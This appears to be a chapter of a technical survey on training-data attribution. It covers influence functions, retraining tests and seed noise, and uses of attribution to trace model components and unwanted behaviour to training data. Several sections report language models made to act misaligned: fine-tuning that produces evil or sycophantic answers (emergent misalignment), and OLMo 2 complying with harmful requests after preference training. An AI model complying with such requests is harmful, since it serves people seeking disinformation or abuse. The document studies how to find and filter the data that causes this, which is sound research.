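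Stronger localisation keeps the samples close, but limiting their movement to 5% of the typical weight size requires a γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the loss gradient is negligible compared with the localisation term, so the samples come almost entirely from the Gaussian prior. Their spread then shows nothing about which weights the data constrain.

The temperature is also part of the difficulty. The LLC formula implies that the average loss per example should rise by LLC/(Nβ). At the standard Nβ of 636, any LLC above about 13 means a rise of more than 0.02 nats. Even a perfect sampler would therefore leave the region if a component had more than about 26 well-constrained directions. At this temperature, the LLC describes a larger neighbourhood than the one where predictions stay the same.

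These results don't contradict Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, which uses deep linear networks with known LLCs. The benchmark starts from optimal weights, whereas a language model checkpoint isn't a minimum of the loss on bracket data. Ji and colleagues also ran only 160 steps, using plain SGLD rather than the RMSProp version that worked best in the benchmark. Adaptive steps might let the sampler explore more efficiently, but they would not change the size of the neighbourhood that β and γ define.

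Researchers who publish LLCs, susceptibilities or Bayesian influence scores for large language models need to report how far their samples moved. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a result describes the geometry around the trained weights or the behaviour of a badly damaged model. Kreer and colleagues used values of γ between 300 and 50,000 for language models. If their weights have a typical size of about 0.02, as the Pythia-1B results roughly imply, localisation alone would allow movements between a fifth of that size and nearly three times it. They used the weakest localisation in the timing experiments and the strongest in the retraining test on Pythia-14M. The method did worse than EK-FAC in that test, so staying closer to the trained weights was not enough to make the scores accurate.

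Keeping samples close to the trained weights also removes much of the reason for sampling. Ji and colleagues found that the loss was almost exactly quadratic in the region where predictions are preserved. Effects beyond the quadratic approximation typically contributed less than 0.1% of the LLC estimate. A researcher who wants only local information could compute the Fisher spectrum with the Lanczos method and apply the ½Σ s/(1 + s) formula instead of sampling.

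The findings don't affect the volume law, the exact covariance formula for influence, or the CIFAR-10 retraining results. The CIFAR-10 test compares predictions with retrained networks, regardless of which weights were sampled. Ji and colleagues studied one model on one synthetic task, so smaller transformers may behave differently.

Samples that move far from θ* can still contain useful information. In Pythia-1B, the SGLD estimates with weak localisation tracked how well a linear model could predict the distance to the last unmatched bracket from the network's activations, with a partial rank correlation of 0.46. None of the local measures did. But changes in the estimates and in the linear model's performance between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimates tracked the slow trend of learning but not the timing of individual improvements.

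## Testing influence estimates against retraining

Between 2020 and 2023, three papers reached different conclusions about how well influence functions predict the result of retraining a deep network without one example. This was partly because they used different tests, and partly because the effect of one example is often smaller than the difference between two ordinary training runs.

### Depth, width and the choice of test

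In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) removed training examples one at a time and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes in a test example's loss. To save time, they continued training from the trained weights without the removed example instead of retraining from scratch.

They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation between the influence estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 to 50 units. It also fell as they added layers, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose. They suggest that the higher curvature makes the approximation less accurate.

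The table shows rank correlations for larger networks, listed from shallowest to deepest. All of them used weight decay except in the last column.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | MNIST, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test image | CIFAR-10, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
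| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Each correlation in the table comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence. With 40 points, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.16, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The drop on MNIST between the smallest network and ResNet50 is too large to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks did better without weight decay, so weight decay does not reliably help.

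The quality of the estimates also depended on which training examples were chosen. For the small convolutional network, the estimates were good for the 100 most influential images but much worse for 100 images with lower scores.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found that neither width nor depth significantly affected the correlation, and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical tests.

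However, they also changed the experiment by computing influence through the last layer only, and retraining only that layer after removing an example. If the earlier layers are frozen, an ordinary classifier's loss is convex in the last layer's weights however deep the network is. Their test therefore avoids the difficulty that depth was supposed to cause, and doesn't refute Basu and colleagues. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they ran each experiment ten times, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation. Both papers found that the estimates scored badly in larger networks.

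Epifano and colleagues have two further objections to the usual test. First, a rank correlation can be high even when the estimates are badly wrong in size. They show two networks with the same correlation of 0.85, and in one of them the predicted changes are far from the measured ones. Second, retraining from the finished weights may not keep the network near its original minimum. When they removed an example and retrained this way, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which they interpret as the network leaving that minimum. They conclude that a low score in such a test isn't evidence that the estimates are wrong, or that they are right.

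### Five assumptions and one lasting limit

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five assumptions that could explain the poor results and found fixes for the first four.

| Assumption | Problem in deep networks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is strictly convex | It has many stationary points | Follow the stationary point nearest to the original weights |
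| The Hessian has a stable inverse | Many eigenvalues are near zero and some are negative | Keep only the directions with the largest eigenvalues |
| The path of training doesn't matter | Retraining may not reach the nearby stationary point | Follow the path |
| Effects at different steps add up, as in TracIn | An early change alters every later step | Include the curvature at each step |
| The weights change in proportion to the change in the data | The perturbed run drifts away from the original | None for long runs |

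The first repair requires only an invertible Hessian at the trained weights. After a small change to an example's weight in the loss, there is exactly one nearby point where the changed loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at the trained weights. As the example's weight changes, this point moves at the rate −H⁻¹g, which is the usual influence function. If training had reached a stationary point, the new point is stationary too. The repair for unstable inverses has a disadvantage, because discarding flatter directions made influence estimates less accurate in the ASTRA experiments.

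The last problem is that differences between two runs can grow during training. If δ is the difference between their weights, one step of gradient descent changes it to approximately (I − ηH)δ. With a step size of 0.01, the difference shrinks by 5% per step in a direction with curvature 5 and is less than 1% of its original size after 100 steps. In a direction with curvature −5, it grows by 5% per step and is about 130 times its original size after 100 steps. The most negative eigenvalue in Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet was about −5, so this growth is realistic if the negative curvature persists.

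They prove an upper limit on the drift. If S is the sum of all the step sizes and the perturbation has size ε, the weights of the two runs differ by at most

CεS(1 + e^(2AS)),

where C and A are constants that depend on the loss. This is a worst case, but the measured drift did grow exponentially in their experiments. They increased the weight of 16 training examples while fine-tuning BERT on a sentiment dataset and while training a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The batches and all other random choices were identical in the original and perturbed runs.

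In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues computed influence scores at a checkpoint, then continued training with slightly less weight on one training example. They repeated this for 32 training examples and measured the loss on 16 test examples after every step. For BERT, the scores correlated well with the measured changes in test loss for the first few steps, but the correlation then fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

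They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps. Within this limit, they suggest correcting a wrong prediction by relabelling the 50 most influential training examples and fine-tuning on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples, but for the ResNet it raised the success rate by only about 2%.

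The limit applies to scores from a single checkpoint and to ordinary, unstable training. MAGIC's results show that a first-order estimate can stay accurate over a whole training run if training is smooth, but MAGIC takes the path of training into account, and the formula qᵀH⁻¹g doesn't.

### How many runs it takes to measure one example

Most developers don't fix the random seed, and a new seed can change a query by more than removing an example does.

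Suppose removing an example raises the loss on a query by 0.01, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one run with the example and one without it has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14. Averaging 100 such pairs reduces the standard error to 0.014, which is still larger than the effect. Reducing it to 0.005, half the effect, would take 800 pairs, or 1,600 training runs, for one example.

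This noise also limits the correlation that any estimator can achieve with the measured effects. If the true effects vary across examples with a standard deviation of 0.01, a perfect estimator would have an expected correlation of about 0.07 with measurements from one pair per example. The expected correlation rises to 0.58 with 100 pairs and 0.91 with 1,000. In this case, one pair per example is therefore too few to distinguish a perfect estimator from a useless one.

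Using the same seed for both runs in a pair reduces the noise if the runs stay close together. The drift that Schioppa and colleagues measured limits this reduction.

Basu and colleagues encountered the problem when they tested influence estimates on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. They removed one influential image at a time and trained the model for two more epochs. The correlation between predicted and measured changes in loss was below 0.15 for both test images. Training for two more epochs on all the data, with nothing removed, lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679.

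Every run had the same amount of extra training, so any part of this change shared by all runs would not affect the ranking. But the change shows how much the loss could still move, and the measured effects varied a lot. Basu and colleagues ask whether removing one image from such a large dataset can change the network enough to measure, and suggest testing groups of images instead.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether averaging over seeds helps. They trained a small network to predict concrete strength, removed individual examples, and repeated each training run with many seeds. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero with a few seeds but approached 0.9 with hundreds. They describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken. The experiment used one query and a small dataset, and its predictions came from unrolled differentiation, so it doesn't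 by itself show that influence functions would do as well.

### Predicting a distribution of trained models

If each seed gives a different network, what the network would do without a particular example also depends on the seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat training as drawing a network at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. Distributional data attribution is the problem of determining how this distribution changes when an example is left out.

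Removing a training example can change how much the query value varies between seeds without changing its average. Suppose the average loss on a query is 1.0 with or without the example, but removing the example raises the standard deviation between seeds from 0.1 to 0.5. Someone who trains only one network without the example is then much more likely to get a loss well above 1.0.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a case like this in a simple regression problem. Removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it modestly but made the predictions much less certain. They also ranked random subsets of two real datasets by their effect on the average and by their effect on the variance. The top 10% of the two rankings shared only 8% of their subsets on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST. On MNIST, influence functions correctly identified examples whose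 removal made the results vary less between seeds. But in a broader comparison, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

This approach also gives a justification for influence functions that doesn't need a convex loss:

1. Train networks with several seeds.
2. For each network, compute the shift H⁻¹g at its own final weights.
3. Add the shift to those weights. The results approximate a set of networks trained without the example.

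The loss can have many minima, so networks from different training runs can have different H and g. Suppose a loss with one weight has two minima, and half of all runs end at each. The curvature is 2 at the first minimum and 10 at the second, and a training example's gradient is 0.1 at both. Removing that example shifts the weight by 0.05 in networks at the first minimum and by 0.01 in those at the second, so the average shift is 0.03.

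The proof compares H⁻¹g with the recursion for unrolled differentiation. When training continues for long enough, the two agree except for a possible component along directions where the loss is flat. (Where H has no inverse, the formula uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts H in the curved directions and ignores the flat ones.) The main conditions are:

- The step size shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough for training to continue making progress.
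- Training converges quickly to a local minimum and not to a saddle point.
- The example's gradient has no component along the flat directions.
- Every nonzero eigenvalue of H stays above some fixed positive value at all the minima.

These conditions are weaker than convexity, but real networks can still violate them. The loss u²v² from the previous section violates the last condition. It is zero along both axes, and at (u, 0) the Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue is 2u², which approaches zero near the origin. Many training runs also stop long before they converge.

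A second proof models the final weights as a sample from the distribution proportional to e^(−βL), which SGLD approximates. When β is very large, nearly all the probability lies at the global minima. In that case, if removing an example changes the loss only slightly, the influence function gives the smooth shift that brings the samples closest to the distribution for the new loss.

In the concrete experiment, the correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller step sizes. The query's gradient had almost no component along the flat directions, so the part that influence functions leave out made little difference in this experiment.

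The argument applies only to movement within each valley. In the two-valley case, suppose the minima are at −1 and 1, and removing the training example raises the share of runs ending near 1 from 50% to 60%. The average weight then rises by about 0.2, far more than the 0.03 from shifts within the valleys. An influence function can't predict this change because it starts from networks already settled in one valley or the other.

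### Removing groups of examples

Removing a group of examples makes the effect easier to measure. If 100 examples each have an effect of 0.01 and the effects add up, removing all of them changes the query by 1. That is ten times the seed spread in the earlier example, so one pair of runs would measure it to within about 14%.

But the influence function becomes less accurate as the group grows, because removing more examples also removes more of the loss's curvature. In the one-weight network that learns the average of its labels, suppose we remove k of the N labels, and the removed labels average d more than the full set. The influence function predicts that the weight falls by kd/N, but it falls by kd/(N − k). If we remove half the labels, the true change is twice the prediction.

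Groups of the same size all have the same error factor, N/(N − k), so their ranking is still perfect and the error would not lower the LDS.

Approximating the curvature can cause much larger errors in the size of influence estimates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that predictions from K-FAC and similar approximations often correlate well with retraining but are wrong by a large factor. If H̃ is the approximation to the curvature matrix H, and v is a training gradient, then H̃⁻¹Hv would equal v if the approximation were exact. To correct the scale without retraining, they choose the number α that makes αH̃⁻¹Hv as close as possible to v across many training gradients, then multiply all the influence scores by α. If H̃ were 100 times too small in every direction, α would be 0.01.

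The correction doesn't change the ordinary LDS, and it only slightly improved scores that depend on the whole distribution. But without it, the distributions EK-FAC predicted did not look reasonable. A single factor can't fix an approximation that is too small in some directions and too large in others.

Training examples in a group can also interact. Removing one of 100 nearly identical images may change nothing, while removing all of them could make the network forget the subject. Adding up the individual effects would miss this. *GUDA* (2026) instead estimates the effect of the whole group directly, by using a short extra training run to make an image generator unlearn the group and comparing the generator before and after.

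### Language models without a construction or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on a full corpus and on a copy without any of the sentences that had a particular property. They then tested whether influence functions would rank the sentences that had taught the model this property among the most influential examples.

The corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The property was one of four grammatical constructions in one set of experiments and a fact, such as the capital of Poland, in the other. Each grammar test used a pair of sentences that differed only in whether they were correct. Sindlinger and colleagues kept the pairs for which the full model scored the correct sentence higher and the filtered model did not.

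For each pair, they subtracted a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one. They ranked a sample of five million training sentences by this difference and counted how many of the top ten contained the construction or fact.

Three influence methods were compared with BM25, a standard search method that scores sentences by the words they share with the query. The table shows the highest precision any influence method reached with the 5.6-billion-token model and with a second model trained on Wikipedia.

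| Property | Correct and incorrect version | Best influence method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words such as "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
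| Facts, general corpus | – | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | 26% | Lower |

BM25 gets a perfect score on reflexives just by matching the pronoun. The correct and incorrect sentences differ only in that word, so subtracting one word-matching score from the other selects sentences that contain the correct pronoun. For facts, the same subtraction leaves only the name of the answer, so BM25 ranks a sentence that mentions only France as highly as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 did much better on facts when it used only the correct sentence.

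A user who wants to explain a model's output usually has no matching incorrect sentence. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for existential "there", questions and facts, but didn't work well for reflexives or words such as "anymore".

Most of the other influential sentences were related to the construction. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" can help the model learn that the pronoun should match "boy". For "anymore", some of the top sentences contained only a negation, and others contained only a word of the same type as "anymore". Precision for reflexives was higher in the smaller models, while related constructions had more influence in the larger ones.

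The models seldom generalised from one word to another within a construction. Among retrieved sentences that contained a word like "anymore", about 30% used a different one from the query. The figure was 11% for existential "there" and below 3% on average for the other two constructions.

Low precision therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the influence estimates are inaccurate. A related sentence may have affected what the model learned, in which case its high rank is correct. The experiment can't settle this, because it removed whole constructions and never retrained the model without the related sentences.

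The evidence on facts is weaker because the researchers had difficulty isolating them. They counted a fact as learned only if the model answered all three wordings of a question correctly. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% on the general corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. That left 52 facts from the general corpus and 261 from Wikipedia that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not.

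For the Wikipedia model, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and 66% mentioned only one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which favours short texts.

They trained each model with one seed, and the full and filtered models saw their data in different orders. Some of the pairs they kept may therefore reflect differences between runs rather than the missing sentences. But filtering had a large effect on some constructions. In the largest model, accuracy on words such as "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

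### When no single source matters

A retraining test can also show that there is little to attribute. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how much a generated image changes when one source is missing from the training data. A source was a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. Diffusion models generate an image by gradually removing noise, so the researchers could use the same initial noise and other random choices with and without the source.

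Retraining a model for every source would have taken too long. Instead, they built each model as an ensemble whose members trained on different parts of the data and whose predictions they averaged. To remove a source, they switched off every member that had seen it. The design works as follows:

- Assign each source to the same number of members, but never give two sources the same combination.
- When one source's members are switched off, every other source still has at least one member that trained on it.

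Six members with three per source give 20 combinations, while 20 members with ten per source give 184,756, more than the number of images in the largest dataset in the experiments.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven datasets. For each generated image, they removed every source in turn and recorded the largest change. On average, this change shrank as the amount of data grew, roughly following a power law. The fit was better for differences between pixels (R² of 0.85) than for differences in content (0.59). The effect of removing a person or an artist also shrank.

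Similarity to a training image becomes a worse guide to what influenced a generated picture as the dataset grows. For example, in a model trained on 1,336 artworks, the training image closest to one generated picture was a portrait by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's work changed the picture substantially. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture almost the same.

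Switching off many ensemble members can change an image even if the missing source had no effect, so the measured change is closer to an upper limit on the source's effect. This makes the small changes in large ensembles more convincing, but part of the decline may occur because ensemble members agree more when they have more data. To check the method, Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on 256 or 1,024 digit images, leaving out a different image each time. The effect was again smaller with more data, but this test covers only small datasets.

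The effect may shrink because a single image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To rule this out, Dai and Gifford divided MNIST into 96 random groups, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data whatever the dataset's size. The effect still shrank between 256 and 8,192 images. But a random group of 85 images is more typical of the whole dataset than a random group of three, so removing it should matter less. In the one-weight network that learns an average, the expected change would fall by a factor of about 5.7 for this reason alone. The test therefore doesn't establish the explanation Dai and Gifford favour, that the remaining images contain the same information as the removed ones.

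They conclude that attributing an output to one source is practically impossible for current image generators. This extrapolates from smaller training sets, since commercial models train on up to about a billion images. The conclusion is also about typical outputs. Earlier work found that even very large models produce near copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million, and removing the original could well change such an output. In an experiment with black-and-white digits, where an image can stay exactly the same after a removal, only 14 of 3,731 outputs did so for every possible removal.

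The result also doesn't show that artists as a group have no effect. A model trained without any paintings would produce very different pictures, even if removing any one painter's work made little difference.

### Wrong estimates and effects close to zero

A low correlation with retraining can mean that the estimator is wrong, that the measurements are too noisy, or that the true effects are all close to zero. Repeating the retraining with a different set of seeds can help separate these cases. If the two sets of measurements agree with each other but not with the estimates, the estimator is wrong. If they don't agree with each other, no estimator can be expected to predict them.

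In the second case, the standard error shows whether the effects are small or the measurements are too noisy to tell. A measured change of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0005 rules out an effect of 0.01. A measured change of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.014 is consistent with no effect and with an effect of 0.03.

The correlation of 0.51 on Iris is probably a real failure of the formula. Basu and colleagues used the exact Hessian, started every run from the same weights and trained on the whole dataset at each step, so there was no noise from seeds or batches. Their ImageNet result is ambiguous because they didn't show that the individual effects were large enough to measure. In Dai and Gifford's largest ensembles, the effects really are small, so an accurate estimator should give every source a score near zero.

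A ranking doesn't show this last case, because some training examples rank highest whatever their scores are. Raw scores can show it, but only if the curvature approximation has the right scale.

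## Tracing internal parts and unwanted behaviour to training data

The query in an influence function can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the loss on a text or the activity of one part of the network, because the formula qᵀH⁻¹g needs only the query's gradient q. This is useful for questions about broad behaviour, such as why a model flatters its users. If a researcher computed influence on a single flattering reply, many of the top-ranked training examples might share only the reply's subject or wording.

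### Influence on a direction inside the network

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss with a direction in the network's activations. At a given layer, the network represents an input text x as a list of numbers, a(x). For some directions v, the inner product vᵀa(x) indicates whether the text has a property such as malice. Such a direction can come from a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features that people can often interpret.

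The query is now vᵀa(x) for a test input x. If q is the query's gradient, a training example's score is again qᵀH⁻¹g, and adding the example changes the concept's activation by about −qᵀH⁻¹g. Kowal and colleagues approximate H⁻¹ with EK-FAC. The activations at one layer don't depend on the weights in later layers, so q is zero for those weights. Because EK-FAC omits coupling between layers, the score doesn't include the example's effect on the later weights.

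A much cheaper score follows from further simplifications. Let J be the derivatives of the test input's activations with respect to the weights, J′ the same for the training example, and s the gradient of the training loss with respect to the example's activations. By the chain rule, the score is vᵀJH⁻¹J′ᵀs. The simplifications are:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does. This leaves vᵀ(JJ′ᵀ)s.
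2. Replace JJ′ᵀ with the identity too, which leaves vᵀs.
3. Training pushes the activations along −s. Replace −s with the difference between the activations for the training response y and for the response y′ that the model would write itself. The result, vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], is called the projection difference.
4. Drop the model's own response. This leaves vᵀa(x, y), the vector filter.

Kowal and colleagues call the low-compute scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The scores are first-order in that they use no second derivatives, but the derivation does not bound the error of any step.

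The second step removes information about how similar the inputs are. For a single layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, JJ′ᵀ is the identity times uᵀu′, where u and u′ are the layer's inputs for the test and training texts. Suppose two training examples have the same vᵀs, but uᵀu′ is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The first has ten times as much influence on the concept, but the two get the same simplified score. This is one reason to expect the simplified scores to do worse when training and test data differ.

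The last step can also change the ranking. Suppose one training response has an activation of 0.8 along v and the model's own response to the same prompt has 0.7, while a second training response has 0.5 and the model's own has −0.2. The vector filter ranks the first training response higher, although the second differs more from the model's own response (by 0.7 rather than 0.1).

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The first two times exclude fitting the curvature matrix, so the vector filter's full speed advantage over those methods is greater than the 20-fold difference measured here.

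### Filtering out the causes of emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kowal and colleagues produced it in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. A language model then rated the results from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

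Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10.

The low-compute scores did better than ordinary influence functions when the training data were close to the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. But on the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong step in a calculation presumably doesn't activate a direction for evil, even if training on many such steps makes the model's other answers worse.

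These results don't show why a direction makes a better query. One possible reason is that a probe summarises many examples of a trait, so it may contain more information than a few test responses. Changing the query clearly affects the scores, though. Concept Influence and ordinary influence use the same curvature and training gradients, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

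Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training examples by sparse-autoencoder feature. They examined a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. They report that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence, but this ratio has no clear meaning because the two scores measure changes in different quantities.

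In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% were toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter had the best result of any method and used the least compute.

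### Influence on one attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ask which training data cause a particular component to form. Their query measures how well the component does its job on a set of test sequences. They also restrict q, g and H to the component's own weights, so the score is

q_cᵀH_c⁻¹g_c,

where c marks the part that belongs to the component. EK-FAC again supplies the inverse.

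The researchers mainly studied induction heads. When a text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head raises the predicted probability that B comes next. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, they scored all the training data from the period in which these heads appear. They then repeated that part of training with the original random seeds and data order, but either removed or duplicated up to 10% of the samples.

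Removing the most influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, showed the same pattern.

The influential samples were often highly repetitive. They included XML, LaTeX, database entries and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Cleaning such text out of the training data might therefore slow the development of a useful mechanism.

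The samples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed, although Chen and colleagues describe the samples as necessary. The heads eventually reached similar strength with and without the intervention, and they continued to develop even when 95% of the samples in the period contributed nothing to training. Influential samples from much earlier or later in training worked about as well as those from the period. The heads seem to form gradually from a common pattern in the data that is more concentrated in some samples.

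Data changes that made the heads form sooner also improved the models' in-context learning, and changes that delayed the heads worsened it. In-context learning was measured by how much better the models predict the 500th token of a text than the first 50. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. However, repetitive text could also teach other components to use earlier context, and the researchers acknowledge that such confounders are possible.

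They then used a language model to extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text strengthened induction heads by 10% to 16% in the four models, and did not measurably harm general language modelling or factual recall. Patterns found with the smallest model helped the 160-million-weight model more than patterns found with that model itself (9.8% versus 2.6%). If this holds more widely, developers could use a small model to search for useful data before training a large one.

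Restricting the gradients to one component leaves out indirect effects. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a training sample that improves the earlier head also helps the later one, but the later head's score doesn't include this effect. Ji and colleagues' weight swaps in Pythia-1B suggest that such indirect effects can be large. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion weights, but for these they only inspected the top samples and didn't retrain.

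### A harmful behaviour in real preference data

Datasets that researchers have deliberately mixed with bad examples may be unusually easy to clean. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a behaviour that nobody planted. The language model OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to train the model to favour the accepted one over the rejected one. The model refused certain harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit on a message spreading false information about a competitor.

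The probe compares differences in activations, all measured in the model from before DPO:

- For each of 150 harmful requests, subtract the average activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's compliant answer. The mean of these differences is the probe.
- For each training pair, subtract the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one.
- Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the probe.

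In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with an explicit or insulting request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied, so the dataset contained contradictory examples of how to respond to similar requests.

Goodfire retrained the model after changing the data and measured harmful answers to 120 new prompts.

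| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 | 63% | None found on three benchmarks |
| Swap accepted and rejected in the top 30,000 | 78% | Slightly worse at maths |
| Remove all pairs from the worst 4 of the 20 models that generated the data | 84% | None found in maths |

At 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than both a language-model judge and a gradient-based ranking, but both did better than the probe with the smallest number of removals. The gradient-based method was an adaptation of LESS, a relative of TracIn that compares compressed gradients, so the experiment doesn't show how the probe compares with influence functions that use EK-FAC.

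Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find suitable requests, Goodfire generated 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without a formatting instruction, from both versions of the model. A language model scored all 3.2 million responses, whereas the training pairs contain only about 756,000. A smaller search might have been enough, but with one this large, the probe probably wasn't the cheapest option for a single behaviour.

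The probe also required someone to have noticed the behaviour first. Goodfire tried to remove this requirement by comparing random prompts with random training pairs and clustering the similarities. Two clusters contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. Goodfire doesn't claim that clustering alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

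### Rewriting examples instead of reweighting them

Swapping labels worked better than removing pairs, which suggests that influential examples are more useful to edit than to delete. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. Their target behaviour is abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Their query is the average log-probability of 300 suitable abstentions.

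In four models with one to seven billion weights, they used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most encourage abstention and those that should most discourage it, each 2.5% of the data. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight in training, or replaced only its responses with ones that either abstained or gave an answer. Every run used the same data order.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and weighting them differently didn't help. Rewriting the same examples changed abstention strongly in the intended direction, much more than rewriting random examples did.

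The one-weight network that learns the average of its labels partly explains this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 relevant examples abstain (label 1) and the other 900 answer (label 0). The network learns to abstain 10% of the time. Deleting 50 of the answers raises this only to 10.5%, but rewriting them as abstentions raises it to 15%. Deletion would therefore do little here even if influence functions were accurate. However, doubling the weight of 50 abstentions would raise the rate to 14.3%, so this model doesn't explain why increasing the examples' weight also failed.

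Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting also doesn't test the influence formula. The predicted effect of the edit is −qᵀH⁻¹(g′ − g), where g′ is the gradient of the rewritten example, but the ranking uses only g. Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, so a large score of either sign seems to identify examples whose instructions are relevant to the behaviour. The direction of the predicted effect was much less reliable.

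They repeated the experiment on safety refusals with OLMo 2 7B. Higher scores are better in all three tests. The first two use harmful requests, and the third, XSTest, checks for excessive refusal.

| Change to the selected examples | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Double the weight of those predicted to help | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
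| Delete those predicted to harm | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite those predicted to help as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
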